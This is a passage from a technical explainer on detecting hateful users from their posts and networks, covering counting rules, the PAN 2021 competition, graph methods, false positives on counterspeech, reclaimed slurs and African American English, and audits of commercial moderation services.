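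An average false positive rate can hide large differences between users. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 5% of the posts by a tenth of harmless users and about 0.56% of the posts by the rest. If everyone posts equally often, it still wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts overall, and a test on randomly chosen posts would give that figure. Yet about 4% of all harmless users now get more than ten flags, and practically all of them belong to that tenth. The operator has to measure false positives user by user to find the problem.

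Users who post more also collect more false flags. At a false-flag rate of 1%, a harmless user with 2,000 posts has a 99% chance of getting more than ten. A fixed limit on flags therefore penalizes people who post often, unless the operator counts only each user's latest posts or uses the share of posts flagged instead. Strike systems, which increase the penalty with each violation, have the same weakness if the strikes never expire.

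The high user threshold also lets hateful users through. If someone has 12 hateful posts and 188 harmless ones, a detector with 60% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags about seven of the hateful posts and two of the harmless ones, nine in all. With a user threshold of 11, the system misses this user about three times in four.

### A counting rule in Nigeria

*Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reports a large field experiment on X (formerly Twitter) that used a strict threshold for posts and a lenient one for users. The researchers wanted to show a video against ethnic hatred to Nigerians who had engaged with such hatred before. They collected more than 1.7 billion posts from over 2.8 million accounts and scored them with a language model trained on Nigerian social media. A second score estimated whether a post targeted an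 ethnic group.

The rule selected anyone who, within 19 months, had written, shared or liked two or more posts that scored above 0.9 for hate and above 0.5 for targeting an ethnic group. This matched 95,140 users, about 3.4% of the accounts. The team reviewed a random sample of 50 and found that about 80% had clearly engaged in ethnic hate.

If two flagged posts are enough to flag a user, the post threshold has to be very strict. The collection holds about 600 posts per account. A harmless user with that many posts has a 12% chance of at least two false flags at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and a 0.2% chance at a rate of 0.01%.

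The 80% is far higher than the precision of most detectors on random posts, but it is easier to reach because a selected user counts as correct if even one of the flagged posts was hateful. If a user has two flagged posts and the detector's errors are independent, a precision of 55% per post is enough to reach 80% per user, because the chance that both flags are wrong is 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%. Errors about the same person are probably not independent, so the true precision per post may have been higher.

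A sample of 50 is also small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. That would mean between about 10,000 and 31,000 of the 95,140 users had not clearly engaged in ethnic hate, some of whom may have been ambiguous cases. The sample can't be used to estimate recall, because nobody checked how many hateful users the rule missed.

An error rate of one in five was acceptable for this experiment because users selected by mistake would at most see a 42-second advertisement in which Nigerian celebrities asked people to respect one another. The campaign reduced hate posts by 2.5% among the users assigned to it, and by an estimated 5.5% among those who received the video. If a platform had used the same list to suspend accounts, roughly 19,000 people might have lost theirs without clear grounds. The rule also counts a like the same as a post, which is reasonable for choosing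 an audience but much harder to defend for punishing users.

### Averages and distributions

Counting flagged posts records only whether each post passed the threshold, while averaging embeddings keeps more information about the posts. In *Exploiting Contextualized Word Representations to Profile Haters on Twitter*, Ceron and Casula (2021) averaged the BERT vectors of all of a user's Spanish tweets to get one vector per person. In *Identify Hate Speech Spreaders on Twitter using Transformer Embeddings Features and AutoML*, Anwar (2021) also extracted embeddings from hundreds of tweets per user and trained a classifier on them.

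The three-number embedding from the earlier example shows what an average can do to a harmless user. The numbers stand for topic, abuse and stance. One user writes 12 insults against immigrants and 188 posts about football, for which all three numbers are 0. Another user campaigns for immigrants and writes 100 replies that quote and condemn insults, plus 100 posts with news about immigration:

| User | Average embedding | Posts scoring at least 0.8 |
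|---|---|---|
| Football fan who insults immigrants | (0.054, 0.048, 0.006) | 12 |
| Campaigner who condemns the insults | (0.9, 0.45, −0.05) | 100 |

The first user's insults barely affect the average because the football posts far outnumber them. The campaigner's average contains nine times as much abuse, all of it quoted from other people. A classifier trained on such averages can tell the two users apart only if it gives enough weight to the small difference in stance. The counting rule catches the first user, but it also labels the campaigner, who has 100 flagged posts.

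Some systems join all of a user's posts into one long text before analyzing them. Schlicht and de Paula (2021) point out in *Unified and Multilingual Author Profiling for Detecting Haters* that this can go wrong when only some of the posts are hateful, and that a moderator needs a detailed justification to ban someone. Unlike an averaged vector, which provides only a number, a counting rule provides a list of posts that the moderator can read and the user can dispute.

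A third method uses the distribution of a user's hate scores. Marzea and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, count how many of the user's posts fall into each, and train a classifier on the counts. The classifier can treat forty posts that score 0.45 as a warning sign, even though none would pass a threshold of 0.5. It can also learn that two posts at 0.9 among 200 near zero usually don't indicate a hateful user.

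A single percentile is a simpler way to summarize a user's scores. In *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation*, Tessa, Moreo and colleagues (2025) studied how 16,828 Reddit users changed after the site closed many communities. They defined a user's toxicity as the 75th percentile of that user's comment scores, the level that a quarter of the comments exceed. A few false positives, such as two in 200 comments, barely affect this measure. But a user with 40 extremely hateful comments among 200 can have a very low score, while someone who swears in 60 gets a high one. This makes the measure better for studying users' habits than for finding offenders.

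Adding up all of a user's scores can give a badly wrong count for that person, even though the sum of calibrated scores is the expected number of hateful posts. If 200 posts score 0.05 each, the sum is 10, but calibration only means that 5% of such posts are hateful across all users. A harmless user with 200 such posts has written no hateful ones, but small overestimates that would never matter for a single post add up to a serious accusation.

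### The PAN 2021 competition

The best-known test of methods that use only a person's posts is a 2021 competition run by PAN, a research series on identifying and profiling authors. *Profiling Hate Speech Spreaders on Twitter Task at PAN 2021* (Rangel, De La Peña Sarracén and colleagues, 2021) describes the data and the results. The data covered 300 users in each of two languages, English and Spanish, with 200 tweets per user. Half of the users in each language were hate speech spreaders, which the organisers defined as users with more than ten hateful tweets. The 66 teams trained their systems on 200 users per language, and the organisers tested the systems on the other 100.

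The organisers looked for spreaders by searching for hateful words, mainly against women and immigrants, and by following the networks of known haters. They then labelled the hateful tweets by hand. Sources differ on how the other half, the non-spreaders, were defined. The competition's web page, PAN's *Profiling Hate Speech Spreaders on Twitter 2021* (2021), describes them as people who had never shared hate speech, as far as the organisers knew. *Fake News and Hate Speech* (2022), a later study of the Spanish data, includes everyone with ten or fewer hateful tweets. If that is right, a user with eight hateful tweets counts as a non-spreader, and a system that flags this user produces a false positive.

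The best English system classified 75% of the test users correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Dukić and Sović Kržić (2021), in *Detection of Hate Speech Spreaders with BERT*, built it by feeding features from BERT to logistic regression. The best Spanish system reached 85%. A team from Palermo and Turin built it by training a neural network on word embeddings of 100 numbers each, and reached 73% in English.

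Embeddings brought little advantage over much simpler methods. Logistic regression on counts of short character sequences, which the organisers included only as a baseline, scored 69% in English and 83% in Spanish. The best Spanish system scored 85%, which means it classified two more of the 100 test users correctly. The margin of error on that score is about seven percentage points either way, so the test can't establish which of the leading systems was best.

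Rangel and colleagues also pooled the predictions of all the teams:

| Error | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Non-spreaders flagged (false positives) | 39.23% | 28.13% |
| Spreaders missed (false negatives) | 34.20% | 16.85% |

In both languages, the systems wrongly flagged harmless users more often than they missed spreaders. In Spanish, the false positive rate was well over one and a half times the false negative rate. The organisers called for more research into this and warned that misclassifying people could have ethical or legal consequences.

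They also concluded that it is feasible to identify potential spreaders "with high precision". That holds only for a sample in which half the people are spreaders, where the pooled Spanish rates give a precision of 75%. If only 1% of 10,000 users were spreaders, the systems would, at the same rates, flag 83 of the 100 spreaders and 2,785 of the 9,900 other users, so under 3% of the flagged users would be spreaders. With the English rates, the figure is 1.7%.

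The pooled rates include weak entries, and the best Spanish system would do better. But if 1% of users were spreaders and that system was equally accurate on spreaders and non-spreaders, only about 5% of the users it flagged would be spreaders. For half of the flagged users to be spreaders, with the same 1% share and unchanged recall, the pooled Spanish false positive rate would have to fall from 28% to about 0.8%.

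Such systems might wrongly flag fewer ordinary users than the competition results suggest, for two reasons. If the organisers found the non-spreaders through the same searches for hateful words, these users probably resemble spreaders more than most Twitter users do. The systems are also five years old, and current language models would probably do better on the same tweets. Neither reason makes a thirtyfold improvement likely without a much stricter threshold, at which the systems would miss more spreaders.

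### Adding the user's network

People tend to connect with others who resemble them, a pattern sociologists call homophily. Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2021) argue in *Modeling Users and Online Communities for Abuse Detection* that this makes a user's connections informative. These connections show whom the person talks to and how that community uses a word. For example, a slur that is hostile in one group of friends may be a greeting in another.

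Early results were encouraging. Ribeiro, Calais and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter*, mapped who retweeted whom among 100,386 users and had annotators judge 4,972 of them from their whole profiles. Hateful users were densely connected, and a method that used these connections identified them with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.88 for methods based on content. Das, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *You too Brutus! Trapping Hateful Users in Social Media*, found that hateful users have distinctive neighbourhoods in the network, and that a model trained on one platform could identify them on another without further training.

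Marzea and colleagues combine a user's posts and connections in a formula:

user score = α × own label + β × share of followers labelled + γ × share of followed accounts labelled

The user's own label is 1 if the counting rule flags the user and 0 if it doesn't. The three weights come from training. Suppose they are 0.5 for the user's own label, 0.3 for the share of followers labelled hateful and 0.6 for the share of followed accounts labelled hateful, and the system flags users who score 0.5 or more. A journalist who reports on extremists might post nothing hateful but have the hateful label on 10% of their followers and 80% of the accounts they follow. The journalist's score would be 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.51, so the system would flag them.

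The team tested this formula, the bins described above and a combination of both on three platforms. The Twitter data covers people who had used triple parentheses, an antisemitic way to mark Jewish names, although some of them used the symbol harmlessly, for instance as a hug. The other two platforms, Gab and Parler, attracted users who wanted little or no moderation. About a quarter of the labelled users in each test were hateful. The last column in this table follows from that share and from the published precision and recall:

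| Platform | Method | Precision | Recall | Harmless users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Simple counting | 65% | 63% | 12% |
| Twitter | Combined | 77% | 89% | 10% |
| Gab | Simple counting | 47% | 34% | 12% |
| Gab | Combined | 43% | 72% | 31% |
| Parler | Simple counting | 47% | 37% | 14% |
| Parler | Combined | 31% | 87% | 66% |

On Twitter, the combined method found many more hateful users and wrongly flagged slightly fewer harmless ones. On the other two platforms, recall more than doubled, but precision fell. On Parler, the combined method flagged about two-thirds of the harmless users. Its precision there was 31%, not far above the 25% that flagging everyone would have achieved.

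F1 does not reflect this, as was also true for single posts. By that measure the combined method was an improvement on Parler, where F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.46. Marzea and colleagues reported each method in the configuration with the best F1, which helps explain why so many harmless users were flagged. The network formula alone did much better on Parler, with precision and recall both at 52%. It wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless users, slightly more than simple counting did, but found many more of the hateful ones. The combined method's wrong flags on Parler came mostly from the distribution of scores, whose best version had a precision of 32% when used without the network.

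The same experiments show that a method that works well on one platform can work poorly on another. The type of model that Das and colleagues had favoured reached an F1 of 0.80 on the Twitter data but about 0.40 on Gab and Parler, even when trained on each platform's own users. Marzea and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in how each platform's users connect and behave. All three datasets lean towards the far right, so the results may not apply to ordinary communities either.

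These methods all miss a careful user whose posts get low scores, unless the user's network connections are enough to flag them. In one case, a Twitter user had written about the "AltRight" purging its opponents, but too few of the user's posts scored high enough for the counting rule. The combined method included network data, which raised the user's score above the threshold, correctly according to the annotators. A network-only method also flagged the user, but it gave most of the surrounding accounts a very high probability of being hateful too.

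### Guilt by association

That last result shows the main danger of network data, which is that a classifier may label users hateful because of the accounts they are linked to. Ahmed and colleagues examined this danger with the users that Ribeiro and colleagues had collected. Annotators had labelled 544 of the 4,972 users as hateful. The team compared ordinary classifiers with GraphSAGE, a neural network for graphs. It summarises the features of the accounts linked to a user by retweets, for example by averaging them, and combines the summary with the user's own features. Repeating this step adds information from the accounts linked to those accounts. The features included word embeddings of the tweets and measures of activity.

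The best version had a precision of 46% and a recall of 77%. It wrongly flagged 492 of roughly 4,400 harmless users. More than half of those 492 had hateful neighbours, compared with 3% of the harmless users it correctly left alone. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about two in three harmless users who had a hateful neighbour, and about 6% of those who had none.

Besides their neighbours, the wrongly flagged users' own tweets probably contributed to the flags. These users used about 16% more words from lists of hateful terms than the harmless users who were not flagged, and their tweets were more negative in tone than those of the hateful users. Ahmed and colleagues read the tweets of 20 of them and judged that five were hateful and had been mislabelled. Others had written offensively or negatively about minorities, but not hatefully. Some of the association with hateful users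 was therefore deserved, and the actual false positive rate was somewhat lower than the published one.

The journal version of the study, *Tackling racial bias in automated online hate detection* (2022), treats guilt by association as a potentially fatal limitation, because a platform could not rely on a method that never overcame it. Combining users' connections with what they write is one partial remedy. Mishra and colleagues report that an early system based only on who followed whom made faulty generalisations about users. When its developers added tweets to the graph, F1 rose from 75% to 79% for racism and from 83% to 84% for sexism, mainly because precision improved.

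Network data also protected some harmless users. Ahmed and colleagues compared the false positive rate for 128 harmless African-American users with the rate for everyone else:

| Model | African-American users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network without network data | 20.3% | 14.8% |
| Neural network with hand-made network features | 10.2% | 10.5% |
| GraphSAGE, averaging the neighbours | 0% | 11.1% |
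| GraphSAGE, weighting the neighbours by importance | 0.7% | 15.3% |

Without network data, the system wrongly flagged 26 of the 128. The best version of GraphSAGE flagged none of them. If it had wrongly flagged them at the same rate as everyone else, it would have flagged about 14, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Homophily is a more plausible one. A word that looks hateful in isolation is often harmless among African-American users who retweet one another, and a model with data on a user's neighbours can learn this without data on anyone's race.

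GraphSAGE apparently flagged none of the 136 African-American users, including the eight whom annotators had labelled as hateful. Its published accuracy for the group was 94.2%, which means about eight errors, and none of them were false positives. The model without network data caught all eight hateful users. GraphSAGE may have learned to interpret the dialect in context, or to classify everyone in this part of the network as not hateful.

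Even on the second reading, GraphSAGE helped harmless users more than it hurt the platform. Half of the eight hateful labels were mistakes by annotators, who had probably taken features of the dialect for hate. GraphSAGE therefore spared 26 harmless people and missed about four hateful ones. But the numbers are small, and the group isn't representative of African-American users. The team selected the group by applying a dialect model to users' tweets and checking the results by hand, so people who tweet mostly in standard English are probably missing.

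Both results can arise because GraphSAGE classifies people partly by their neighbours. Harmless neighbours make a harmless user whose words look suspicious less likely to be flagged, but hateful neighbours raise the risk for a harmless user such as a researcher, a relative or an opponent who retweets extremists to expose them. Ahmed and colleagues accept a lower false positive rate for African-American users than for others, on the grounds that earlier systems had wrongly suppressed African-American users' speech. That argument does not cover the hundreds of other harmless users whom the model still flagged.

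## Which harmless speech is flagged most often

Detectors often wrongly flag four kinds of harmless speech: neutral mentions of a group, counterspeech, reclaimed slurs, and dialect, especially African American English. Each shares words or grammar with posts that annotators have labelled hateful. Each also makes up a small share of all posts, so a detector can wrongly flag many posts of one kind and still have a low overall false positive rate.

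### Testing one kind of post at a time

Functional tests, a method from software engineering, reveal such failures by checking one ability of a program at a time with cases written for that purpose. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied the method to hate speech detection in *HateCheck*, which has 3,728 short English cases in 29 tests, 18 for hateful speech and 11 for harmless speech. They chose the tests from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Several of the employees worried about systems that flag people for quoting abuse to criticise it.

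Most cases come from templates with a blank for one of seven groups, such as women, Muslims or immigrants. Each harmless case differs as little as possible from a hateful one. For example, "I love immigrants" is matched with "I hate immigrants", so a detector that reacts only to the word "immigrants" must get one of them wrong. Five annotators checked every case, and the team dropped any case where fewer than four agreed with the intended label.

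The table shows how often three models wrongly flagged the harmless cases. Röttger and colleagues tested the two BERT models. The Llama-3 figures come from *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), which averages results across prompts with different definitions of hate speech.

| Harmless cases | First BERT | Second BERT | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 79% | 41% | 8% |
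| Positive statement about a group | 78% | 47% | 15% |
| Counterspeech that quotes hate | 73% | 67% | 94% |
| Counterspeech that refers to hate | 71% | 70% | 80% |
| Reclaimed slur | 60% | 67% | 71% |
| Swearing with no target | 1% | 0% | 6% |

Swearing alone does not cause the wrong flags, probably because the training data contains plenty of harmless swearing. Llama-3 did far better than the BERT models on mentions of groups, but it flagged nearly all the counterspeech that quoted hate. It also missed fewer than 8% of cases in every test of hateful speech, so it apparently flagged almost anything that contained a hateful phrase. Mistral, another model in the same comparison, flagged less of the counterspeech that quoted hate (77%) but missed 42% of the implicit hate.

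Newer language models do much better. The four that *Same Sentence, Different Construct* tested in September 2026 had a balanced accuracy of 0.953 to 0.966 on HateCheck. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless cases left unflagged, so each model's two error rates averaged less than 5%. The scores may be slightly too high because HateCheck has been public since 2021 and could be in the models' training data. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) raise this risk for the models they tested in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*.

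A functional test doesn't measure how common each kind of post is. If counterspeech makes up 1% of harmless posts, flagging 70% of it adds only 0.7 percentage points to the overall false positive rate. But people who often write counterspeech can soon exceed a limit on flagged posts.

### Neutral mentions of a group

A classifier may flag a harmless sentence such as "My neighbours are Muslim" if "Muslim" appeared mostly in abusive posts in the training data, because the word itself then counts as evidence of hate.

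Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, measured how much wrongful flagging depends on the group mentioned. They fine-tuned BERT on a random 80% of 27,665 labelled Gab posts, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. For each group term, they calculated the share of posts that the classifier wrongly flagged. This share ranged from 0.03 for "Buddhist" to 1.00 for "bisexual" and several other terms, with an average of 0.58 over all terms.

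The extreme values are less reliable than they look. Each post was in the test portion about 20 times, and "non-binary" appeared in only 13 test results, so these probably all came from a single post. The average false positive ratio is also suspiciously high. Davani and colleagues define their ratios as errors divided by all posts with the term, and the average for missed hate speech was 0.12. Added together, the two averages would mean that the classifier was wrong about 70% of the posts for a typical term, which is worse than random guessing. The study is better evidence of differences between groups than of the actual false positive rates.

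Those differences followed stereotypes, which the researchers measured by comparing the word vector of each group's name with the vectors of words for warmth and competence. Groups whose names were less similar to these words had more false positives and more missed hate speech. Human labels can contribute to such a pattern. In a separate experiment, 857 Americans labelled 56 posts about eight groups, and labelled more of them hateful when they considered the group competent.

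The obvious remedy would be to add more harmless mentions to the training data, and larger language models have in effect been trained on more of them. In the matched sentences of *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, most of the differences in false positives between groups disappeared.

Differences in how often the models missed hate speech remained. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. The two models' explanations often described an attack on "women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, although they treated the same words about trans people as an attack on a group.

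### Counterspeech

"Calling immigrants lazy is unfair" repeats an insult in order to reject it. Philosophers say that such a sentence mentions the insult without using it. A text that mentions an insult and one that uses it can have very similar embeddings, as in the earlier example of an insult and its reply.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether language models can distinguish using hateful language from mentioning it. They paired hateful statements with replies written by experts. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies. When the task was only to identify hate speech, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.89% of the replies, an older GPT-3.5 model 26%, and a RoBERTa classifier 18%.

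In tests that covered both hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies in which it had mistaken mention for use, but only 4.5% of the others.

The share of replies to hatred that GPT-4 flagged also varied with the group under discussion. It was 12.2% for replies about Jewish people, 4.8% for those about Muslims and 0.8% for those about migrants. GPT-4 flagged 29% of the replies that contained quotation marks, even though these ought to show that the words are someone else's, and 7% of the rest. Judging by the percentages, only about seven replies had quotation marks, so chance could explain this gap.

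The team then tried to teach GPT-4 the distinction through its prompt. One version explained that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, another gave examples, and a third combined both with an instruction to reason step by step:

| Prompt | Counterspeech wrongly flagged | Hate speech caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.89% | 80.00% |
| With explanation | 5.41% | 79.81% |
| With examples | 5.02% | 79.81% |
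| With explanation, examples and reasoning | 1.55% | 77.61% |

The last prompt prevented more than four-fifths of the wrong flags but lowered recall by 2.4 percentage points. Such a prompt works only with a model that takes instructions. A classifier on frozen embeddings needs labelled counterspeech in its training data instead.

Newer models are not necessarily better at this. Sabadin and colleagues tested a small version (0.6 billion parameters) of Qwen3Guard, a 2025 model that screens requests to chatbots, and it flagged about 65% of the counterspeech. Qwen3Guard is not intended for moderating hate speech, but an operator looking for a cheap model might well use it that way.

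### Reclaimed slurs

HateCheck's harmless cases include "We fought hard for queer rights". The word "queer" is an insult, though, when a stranger shouts it at someone. Its meaning often depends on who is speaking and to whom, and the text may not contain that information.

The early detectors reacted mainly to the slur itself. One of the BERT models flagged 60% of the hateful cases with slurs and 60% of the harmless cases with reclaimed slurs. The other flagged 41% of the hateful cases and 67% of the reclaimed ones. This is worse than the similar rates that a model ignoring context would normally produce, perhaps because the two tests contain different slurs.

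*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the tests to ten more languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. MultiPRIDE, a 2026 competition with nineteen teams at the Italian evaluation campaign EVALITA, partly fills this gap. Its 4,983 posts date from 2020 to 2022 and all contain terms connected with LGBTQ+ people (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, 2026). Five native speakers judged whether each post used the term in a reclaimed way, and the organisers tried to balance the annotators by gender and LGBTQ+ identity.

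| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Share reclaimed | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| Annotator agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Best macro F1 from text alone | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Reclaimed posts that system recognised | 79% | 59% | 37% |

The best English system, which gave the language model Claude 4.5 Haiku extra information about reclaimed terms, still missed 63% of the reclaimed posts. A platform that removed every post containing a slur that the system did not label as reclaimed would remove all of these. The 63% is not a false positive rate for hate speech, though, because a post that isn't reclaimed may be neutral. The annotators hardly agreed about the English posts, so no system could have matched their labels closely.

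Italian may have been easier partly because of its vocabulary. Some Italian slurs appeared only in reclaimed posts, whereas "trans" appeared in 451 posts that were not reclaimed and five that were. A system can do well on such data by learning which label each word usually has. The organisers also selected posts with words such as "pride" and "rainbow", which gave systems easier clues than they would usually have on a platform.

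In a second part of the competition, teams could use users' profile descriptions, which were available for Italian and Spanish. These helped little and often hurt, even though reclamation depends on who is speaking. The best Italian score rose from 0.898 to 0.902, while the best Spanish score fell from 0.778 to 0.738. Of the 22 team entries scored both with and without profiles, 14 did worse with them. The largest gain was 0.03 and the largest loss 0.15. Two teams blamed uninformative profile text, such as "Music lover", for obscuring the useful clues.

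Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained a model to estimate how likely each author was to belong to the LGBTQ+ community. Their best scores, 0.856 in Italian and 0.695 in Spanish, were below those of the organisers' plain BERT models. Even a successful version would be hard to justify on a platform, because it would keep an estimate of each user's sexuality or gender identity. Tedeschini and Fasulo do not endorse using the model to infer or expose anyone's identity.

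Clearer instructions have not solved the problem. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general language models and four moderation systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the community targeted by the slur had judged each post. No system's decisions reliably matched theirs, and all the systems did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. When the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, the models' explanations changed more than their decisions. The general models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, so newer models may respond better.

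### African American English

"She at the library studying" is an ordinary sentence in African American English, which can omit "is". A detector may give it a higher hate speech score than the standard version if annotators mistook the dialect for rudeness, or if the training data has few harmless examples of the dialect.

Two studies from 2019, as Sabadin and colleagues recount, showed that hate speech classifiers disproportionately flag African American English. Sap and colleagues found that features of the dialect were associated with toxicity in widely used hate speech datasets, and that models trained on them were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, and all five predicted abuse at substantially higher rates in African American English than in standard American English.

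In 2019, Sap and colleagues also tested a remedy, which was to tell annotators the likely dialect of a tweet. Those annotators were significantly less likely to call the tweet offensive, so some of the bias comes from the labels. Sap and co-authors later found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels would make both errors.

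In 2025, a widely used BERT classifier still produced more false positives for African American English than for standard American English at almost every threshold. *How AI Fails* tested it on 10,000 tweets in each variety. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for standard American English. For "identity hate", the averages were 0.046 and 0.005.

These gaps probably overstate the effect of dialect alone. The test treated all 20,000 tweets as harmless, although some may have been real insults. Another model had estimated the dialects from the wording. The two sets of tweets can also differ in subject and amount of swearing. A fairer test would score the same message in both dialects.

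Some of the evidence on newer language models is indirect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training. Their ratings matched human preferences less often on African American texts, by about four percentage points on average, and frequently favored mainstream English. Reward models do not detect hate speech, but language models trained with them may learn the same preference and apply it in moderation.

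Besides better labels, network data is another possible remedy. Adding it removed the false positives among African-American users in the experiment described earlier, though this may have happened because the classifier stopped flagging anyone in that part of the network.

### How much hate speech the remedies let through

Each of these remedies could give hateful users a way to avoid detection. They can put an insult in quotation marks and pretend to object to it, or claim to belong to the group they are attacking. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt might protect harmful posts written to look like counterspeech.

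In the study, the best prompt prevented about 73 wrong flags per 1,000 counterspeech posts but missed about 24 more of every 1,000 hateful posts. If both errors are equally bad, a rough estimate from these figures is that the prompt is worth using as long as hateful posts are no more than about three times as common as counterspeech. If a wrong flag is four times as bad as a missed hateful post, the limit rises to about twelve times. The estimate leaves out other harmless posts, on which the study did not test the prompt, and users who adapt to the new rule.

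For reclaimed slurs, the price can be much higher. Three systems from MultiPRIDE made very different choices on the Spanish posts:

| System | Reclaimed posts recognised | Other posts mistaken for reclaimed |
|---|---|---|
| The Hate Busters, the best by F1 | 59% | 6% |
| Avahi, with Claude 4.5 Haiku | 91% | 23% |
| Challenger, with frozen embeddings | 88% | 27% |

A platform might exempt every post that the system classifies as reclaimed. The published rates imply that switching from the first system to *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* would then exempt 25 more reclaimed posts in the test, but also 104 more that are not reclaimed. Not all of those 104 are hateful, but the exemption would be easy to abuse.

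A better model can reduce both errors at once. Sabadin and colleagues, who all work for or advise a company that develops detection systems, ran five open systems on HateCheck and its multilingual version. They compared the share of harmless look-alikes that each system flagged with the share of implicit hate that it missed:

| System | English: harmless flagged | English: hate missed | Arabic: harmless flagged | Arabic: hate missed |
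|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53% | 61% | 4% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 52% | 42% | 44% | 52% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41% | 15% | 43% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26% | 9% | 29% | 63% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 61% | 1% | 69% | 16% |

In English, the larger Qwen3Guard flagged fewer harmless posts and missed less hate speech than the smaller one. In Arabic, it also flagged fewer harmless posts but missed more hate speech, so a platform that checked only false positives would have counted the result as an improvement.

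The fine-tuned encoder had an AUC of 0.52 for telling implicit hate from the harmless English cases, barely better than guessing, so no threshold would separate the two well. Raising the threshold would let through harmless speech and implicit hate at almost the same rate. PolyGuard's AUC was 0.87, and it might do well at a threshold higher than the test's default of 0.5. Human annotators had a balanced accuracy of 0.99 on the same cases, although the English test includes only cases on which most annotators had agreed.

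Changing the written definition can also shift errors in unexpected ways. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* added HateCheck's own definition to the prompt. The models that had missed more hate speech against women still did, even though the definition lists sex, and one model began to miss hate speech against immigrants, whom the definition does not name.

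## What audits of deployed systems found

Researchers could download most of the detectors described so far and inspect their embeddings and scores. The systems that companies sell, or run on their own platforms, are usually closed. An outsider can send them a text and see the result, but not the training data, the embedding or the weights.

### How to test a closed system

An auditor submits texts that people have labelled hateful or harmless and compares the system's outputs with the labels to measure its false positive rate and recall. The auditor can then change one word in a text and submit it again. If "My neighbours are Christian" scores 0.1 and "My neighbours are Muslim" scores 0.4, the changed word caused the difference, whatever the system's design.

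Many commercial services return only scores, and each customer picks a decision threshold. An auditor who uses 0.5 will find more wrong flags and less missed hate speech than occur on a website that uses 0.9. Other systems return only a verdict, so the auditor can't tell whether a harmless post narrowly reached the threshold or far exceeded it.

Audits usually take their test texts from research datasets, so the precision they measure is too high, as in other published tests. The false positive rate is probably too high as well, because many of the harmless texts in these datasets resemble hate speech.

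Results also go out of date, sometimes without anyone noticing. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, the free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell by 49%.

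Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention. If someone quoted a long piece of abuse and then condemned it, the score could depend on the quotation alone.

### Five commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* reports an audit of five services that websites can use to screen comments. Between March and August 2024, the team sent them more than five million queries, using texts from four datasets. ToxiGen contains machine-written statements, many of them implicitly hateful, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains posts that often rely on stereotypes. Civil Comments has longer comments, averaging 48 words, and HateXplain has short posts with more explicit abuse.

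Each cell in this table gives the share of harmless texts that the service flagged, followed by the share of hateful texts that it missed:

| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7% / 52% | 13% / 25% | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 6% / 54% | 9% / 53% | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% |
| Perspective | 1% / 75% | 22% / 55% | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% |
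| Microsoft Azure | 16% / 64% | 32% / 42% | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% |
| Google Natural Language | 39% / 36% | 50% / 22% | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% |

(For OpenAI on ToxiGen, the audit gives a miss rate of 33%, which doesn't fit its published accuracy of 70.3%. The table uses 54%, which does.)

Every service's false positive rate varies with the dataset. Perspective wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless texts in ToxiGen and 42% of those in HateXplain. It did well on Civil Comments, but Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, also published that dataset and may have trained the model on similar comments.

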